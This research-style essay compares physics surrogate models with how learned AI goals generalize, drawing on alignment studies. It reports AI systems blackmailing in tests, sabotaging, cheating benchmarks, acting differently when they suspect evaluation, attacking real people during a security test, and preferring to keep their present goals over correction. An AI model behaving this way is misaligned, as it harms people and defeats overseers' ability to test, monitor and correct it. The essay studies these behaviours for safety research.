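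Kutasov and colleagues think Claude blackmailed people in a test because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the test gave it tools and a job to do. Without relevant safety training, in their view, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI. Two observations support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training the pretrained model on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the later training stayed the same. A larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the constitution, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

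Hunter and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a simple fallback, in which fine-tuning changes behaviour only near its own data. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B tended to move unrelated propensities toward the pretrained version of the model, undoing part of its post-training. Across the 24 propensities, the average shift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the pretrained and post-trained versions. Fine-tuning on neutral data also moved the model in that direction, though less consistently (0.43). This looks more like Göring and colleagues' network, which forgot one valley when they retrained it on the other, than like a surrogate returning to a constant.

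New training may have little influence on distant situations, leaving the earlier behaviour in place there, and it may separately weaken what the previous stage taught. To distinguish these effects, researchers could give a model a distinctive harmless habit, fine-tune it on something narrow, and measure whether the habit survives as prompts get further from the new data. Far from that data, the habit would disappear if the model fell back on a bland default, but persist if it returned to its earlier behaviour.

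Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. A developer could not have predicted the difference from the fine-tuning data alone.

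## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it break?

Language models and surrogates generalize in some similar ways, but that alone doesn't show that results about surrogates apply to goals. Some of those results are mathematical and hold for any function fitted to examples. Others depend on features of physics that goals may not share.

### What holds for any fitted function

Non-identifiability can arise whether a function outputs temperatures or a chatbot's words. It can be a problem even if a language model's training text is so varied that almost nothing lies strictly outside its support, because very rare situations hardly affect the loss. If prompts of a certain kind make up a share $q$ of the text, and two models' losses on them differ by $D$, that adds only $qD$ to the gap between their average losses. If $q$ is one in a billion and $D$ is 20, $qD$ is 0.00000002.

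Reizinger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More than Statistical Generalization* that two language models can assign almost the same probabilities to text, and so have the same test loss, but still behave very differently. These differences can appear when the models apply a rule outside the range of their training, when they learn from examples in a prompt, or when developers fine-tune them. So even a thorough comparison of two models before fine-tuning might not show how they will differ after it.

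This part of the comparison does not depend on an analogy, but it shows only that training can leave a goal undetermined, not which goal an agent will learn.

### Findings that outlasted the networks

Some researchers expect more to carry over, because earlier findings about neural networks have survived large changes in the networks. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with tiny deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Later kinds of network are also vulnerable to them, and training on such inputs is still the main partial remedy. Biology has a similar precedent, since much of what a group of biologists learned in the mid-twentieth century from viruses that infect bacteria also applied to complex organisms.

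However, those biologists already knew a lot about complex organisms and could check which findings carried over. Researchers predicting the goals of future AI systems can't yet make that check. The precedents are a good reason to test surrogate findings on agents, but researchers learned that adversarial examples were a general problem only after looking for them in one type of network after another.

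### Is a goal too high-level?

The inductive biases of surrogates concern things like smoothness and straight lines, which seem far removed from honesty or a desire for power. The online post *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* argues that developers need to understand which policies a model tends to learn, because they will never be able to train it on every context it will meet. A commenter made a similar objection, that "inductive bias" usually refers to something much lower-level than scheming. The author agreed and said this was why he tried to avoid the term, preferring "generalization propensities". But he added that a theory of high-level tendencies must still be consistent with theories of simpler ones.

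A formula shows how the two levels fit together. Suppose that training on data $D$ produces the function $f$ with probability $P(f\mid D)$, and let $G(f)$ be the goal that an agent with this function pursues. Then the probability of goal $g$ is

$$P(g\mid D)=\sum_{f:\,G(f)=g}P(f\mid D).$$

A bias toward some functions always implies a bias toward some goals. But nobody can calculate the resulting bias for a large network, because that would require knowing which goal each possible function produces.

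Researchers can still measure the higher-level bias directly. Vafa and colleagues did this with their inductive bias probe, and Brown and Young by letting maze agents choose between objects. Neither group had to derive its result from the behaviour of single units. The objection therefore rules out predicting goals directly from activation functions, but not running the same kind of experiment at a higher level.

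### What could replace the equation?

Engineers can use the heat equation to calculate how badly any proposed temperature violates it, even in a situation that no one has solved. No formula measures how badly an action violates the developers' intentions. The nearest substitute is a written statement of principles, such as Claude's constitution. Like an equation, it applies to situations nobody has supplied an answer for. Kutasov and colleagues' training on ethical advice worked much better when the answers followed the constitution.

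Written principles are only a partial substitute for a governing equation, because somebody has to judge whether an answer follows them. If the judge is a language model, it is a fitted function like the surrogate, and may be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where developers most need it. Many different policies could also comply with a document that asks for honesty and helpfulness, whereas the heat equation has exactly one solution once its initial and boundary conditions are set.

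Researchers can check at least one principle without deciding which action is right. The constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this property evaluation invariance. If $t$ is a sign that a situation $x$ is a test, it requires

$$P(a\mid x,t)=P(a\mid x)$$

for every action $a$. Any difference between the two sides is a violation, much like the residual of a PDE. This check has a familiar weakness, though. A model that always cheats would pass it, just as a rod at zero degrees everywhere satisfies the heat equation.

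### Does pretraining change the picture?

Most surrogates start from random weights and learn a single kind of problem, whereas language models learn from a wide range of text before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way. That text describes many human goals, so a few examples might be enough to point the model to the right one.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee this. Vafa and colleagues' orbit transformer was also trained on sequences before its fine-tuning, but it still didn't find Newton's law. Liu and colleagues put that pretraining dataset at 20 billion tokens.

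Distance from the training data also matters after pretraining. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' political views shifted less on questions whose meaning was further from those conversations. But the training also affected their behaviour beyond that topic, on a separate test of gender bias.

Pretraining makes the surrogates' default behaviour a poor guide to a language model's. A language model that falls back on its pretraining can produce a detailed plan, perhaps one that resembles science fiction in its training data. Knowing that simpler networks extrapolate with straight lines or constant guesses would not help a developer predict what that plan contains.

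### Plausible errors and competent ones

Surrogates can fail in ways that aren't obvious, giving wrong answers that are smooth and internally consistent. FourCastNet forecast believable moderate storms in place of Category 5 cyclones, and models of the Duffing oscillator can have a false resting point that looks like a real one. These failures are therefore closer than they may seem to those of an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

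The remaining difference is what happens when the system gets better. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions should make the agent more competent, but if the scores are biased, it will also get better at pursuing the wrong goal.

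For example, suppose an agent controls a heater, and its designers want a rod to reach 100 degrees but no more. The heater in training could never exceed 100, so the agent learned that hotter is always better. It now has a stronger heater, which raises the rod's temperature by one degree per unit of power. The agent chooses the power $p$ that maximises

$$\hat T(p)-0.1\,p,$$

where $\hat T(p)$ is the temperature its surrogate predicts and the second term is the cost of power. If the surrogate levels off at 100 degrees, a power of 100 scores 90 and a power of 300 scores only 70, so the agent stops at 100. Correcting the surrogate raises the score for 300 to 270, and the agent overheats the rod.

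Fixing an error like this one improves a surrogate used only for prediction, but it can also remove an accidental limit on the damage an agent can do.

### Errors that correct themselves

Agents can also correct some of their own mistakes. If an agent believes that a steel rod is copper, its predictions soon won't match the thermometer readings, and a capable agent will look for the reason. It doesn't need its designers to point out the error, because a false belief about the rod makes it worse at whatever it is trying to do.

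A wrong goal produces no such disagreement. Let $V_g(g')$ be how well an agent would do by its present goal $g$ if it adopted the goal $g'$. Usually

$$V_g(g)\ge V_g(g'),$$

because an agent that keeps pursuing a goal is more likely to achieve it. A model that values long answers, for instance, would see a change to valuing short ones as a loss. It has no external measurement that would show its preference to be mistaken.

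One exception is an agent that wants to have the goals its developers intended, which gives it a reason to treat a mismatch between those goals and its own as an error. But it also has to learn that desire from training, and the desire could generalize badly too.

Most surrogates can't correct themselves either and keep returning whatever their weights produce, so this argument may not count against the comparison. The ones that can, such as the DeepONets that Zhu and colleagues retrained for each new problem, need an equation or new measurements. Without that correction, surrogates resemble an agent's goals more than its factual knowledge, and their failures may be better evidence about how goals generalize than about how capabilities do.

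### Does simplicity help skills more than goals?

Some alignment researchers see a further asymmetry between capabilities and goals. Training tends to favour simple functions, and a simple function that fits many observations often describes the world well because the laws of nature are regular. General skill also reduces the loss on almost any task, so even a coding exercise with a badly written grader can teach a model to program, or at least to find weaknesses in graders.

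By contrast, the simplest goal that explains a model's rewards need not be the one its developers had in mind. Suppose human raters give answers a score of

$$r=v+b,$$

where $v$ is what the developers value and $b$ is a consistent bias, such as a liking for flattery. The function with the lowest loss is $v+b$, so a perfect fit includes the bias. Surrogates have the same problem with systematic errors in their data. A weather model that reproduces ERA5 perfectly, for example, also underestimates the winds in cyclones. But meteorologists can measure the real wind and discover the bias, while no instrument measures $v$.

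Ngo and colleagues agree that training can favour simple goals that aren't desirable, but they also give an example in which simplicity may have helped. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and the model also followed instructions in French. "Follow instructions" may be a simpler goal than "follow instructions in English".

A more optimistic argument is that training leads networks to one of a small number of natural generalizations, and that doing what people want is probably among them. This seems reasonable for CoinRun, where the plausible goals were the coin, the wall and the right-hand direction. Even if 1,000 goals are equally likely, ten yes-or-no facts are enough to identify the right one, provided the facts distinguish between the candidates. But a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is to appear helpful may give the same answers in every situation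 that developers can set up. Developers would then need other evidence, such as the network's internal calculations.

Today's models are some evidence against a very strong asymmetry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The asymmetry is a good reason to supervise goals more carefully than skills, but it doesn't establish that goals will usually generalize badly.

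### Agents that suspect a test

An agent's actions affect which situations it faces next. A surrogate's errors can also lead it into unfamiliar states during a rollout, but an agent may seek out such states because they help it achieve its goal. A small difference between two agents' goals can therefore lead them into very different situations.

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently, whereas a surrogate does the same calculation for an engineer's test profile as it would in real use. Ngo and colleagues describe how an agent with a long-term goal its developers don't want could behave well during training to avoid modification and gain their trust, then change its behaviour as soon as it detected that training had ended.

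A test-aware agent could change its behaviour greatly in response to a tiny sign in the input that it is being tested. In Shikhman's experiments with boundary data, by contrast, the error grew smoothly as the data moved away from the training data. Such a change in behaviour doesn't require sophisticated planning. Ngo and colleagues mention simulated organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards.

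Current models often consider whether they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

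A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic examined the model's internal values during automated audits to see whether this awareness affected its choices. According to cheema, 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5 received a score meant to show that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But cheema finds the published wording confusing and points out that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

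In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's instructions saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across the whole benchmark, but it did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the comparison with and without the added line covers only one environment.

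Models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So a model's stated belief that it is in a test may not be what causes its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated.

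Test awareness is a new version of the non-identifiability problem. Let $z$ measure how strongly a situation looks like a test to the agent, and let $h(x,z)$ be a change in behaviour that is zero whenever $z$ is high. No test that the agent recognises can reveal $h$. An engineer can always run a surrogate on the exact inputs of interest, but a safety researcher may not be able to simulate a dangerous situation harmlessly and still convince the agent that it is real.

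Developers have partial answers to this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research, and analysed how well the models could distinguish a test from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) identifies test awareness as an issue for fixed tests. OpenAI combines these tests with monitoring of real use and audits that look for failures. Monitoring removes the need to imitate real use convincingly, but it can find a failure only once the model is in a position to cause harm.

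### What would the frequency of a goal be?

Spectral bias is the surrogate finding that is hardest to apply to learned goals. The frequency of a temperature profile describes how quickly the temperature changes along the rod. Defining the frequency of a goal requires a similar measure of distance between situations.

Mathematicians have a version for yes-or-no features. Describe a situation by features $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each equal to 1 or −1. One can write any rule that gives each situation a number as

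$$f(x)=\sum_S c_S\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of features. The number of features in $S$ acts as a frequency, because a product of many features changes sign more often as the situation changes.

In Shah and colleagues' game, let $x=1$ if monsters are present and $x=-1$ if they aren't, and let $f$ be the value an agent places on shields. An agent that always values shields has $f=1$, and one that values them only when monsters are present has $f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x$. The trained agent's behaviour lay between the two, as if it had learned the constant term before the $x$ term. But monsters were almost always present in training, so $x$ hardly varied. The lack of examples without monsters explains the result without any bias toward low frequencies.

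A rule's frequency also depends on the choice of features. The rule $f=x_1x_2$ has frequency 2, but if a network computes $y=x_1x_2$ as an internal feature, the same rule is $f=y$, with frequency 1. The rod has a natural physical coordinate, but nobody knows the right coordinates for the situations in which a language model might lie. Spectral bias also failed to explain many of the surrogates' own extrapolation errors. Applying it literally to goals has no good support.

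### Which lessons carry over

A few lessons from surrogates apply to learned goals by logic alone, although surrogates make them easier to see. Good behaviour in training does not determine behaviour in situations that training barely covers, and more examples of the same kind don't change that. Good behaviour in tests that an agent recognises does not determine how it will behave outside them. Several copies of a model may also agree because they share a bias.

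Experiments on agents and language models themselves support other lessons. Fine-tuning tends to have less effect further from its data, and earlier training can influence what a model learns later. A few examples that distinguish the intended goal from its alternatives can matter more than many that don't. The matching results in physics make these patterns more credible, but they can't be used to predict the quantities involved. For example, measurements on a heated rod could not have predicted the share of counterexamples that agents needed, which differed greatly even between mazes.

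Straight-line growth, a return to the best constant guess and the learning of slow variations first are only hints about how learned goals might generalize. Some of these hints can be tested, for example by checking whether a reward model's scores keep rising as answers become more extreme. But a surrogate has no reason to hide an error or resist correction, so researchers can study those behaviors only in agents.
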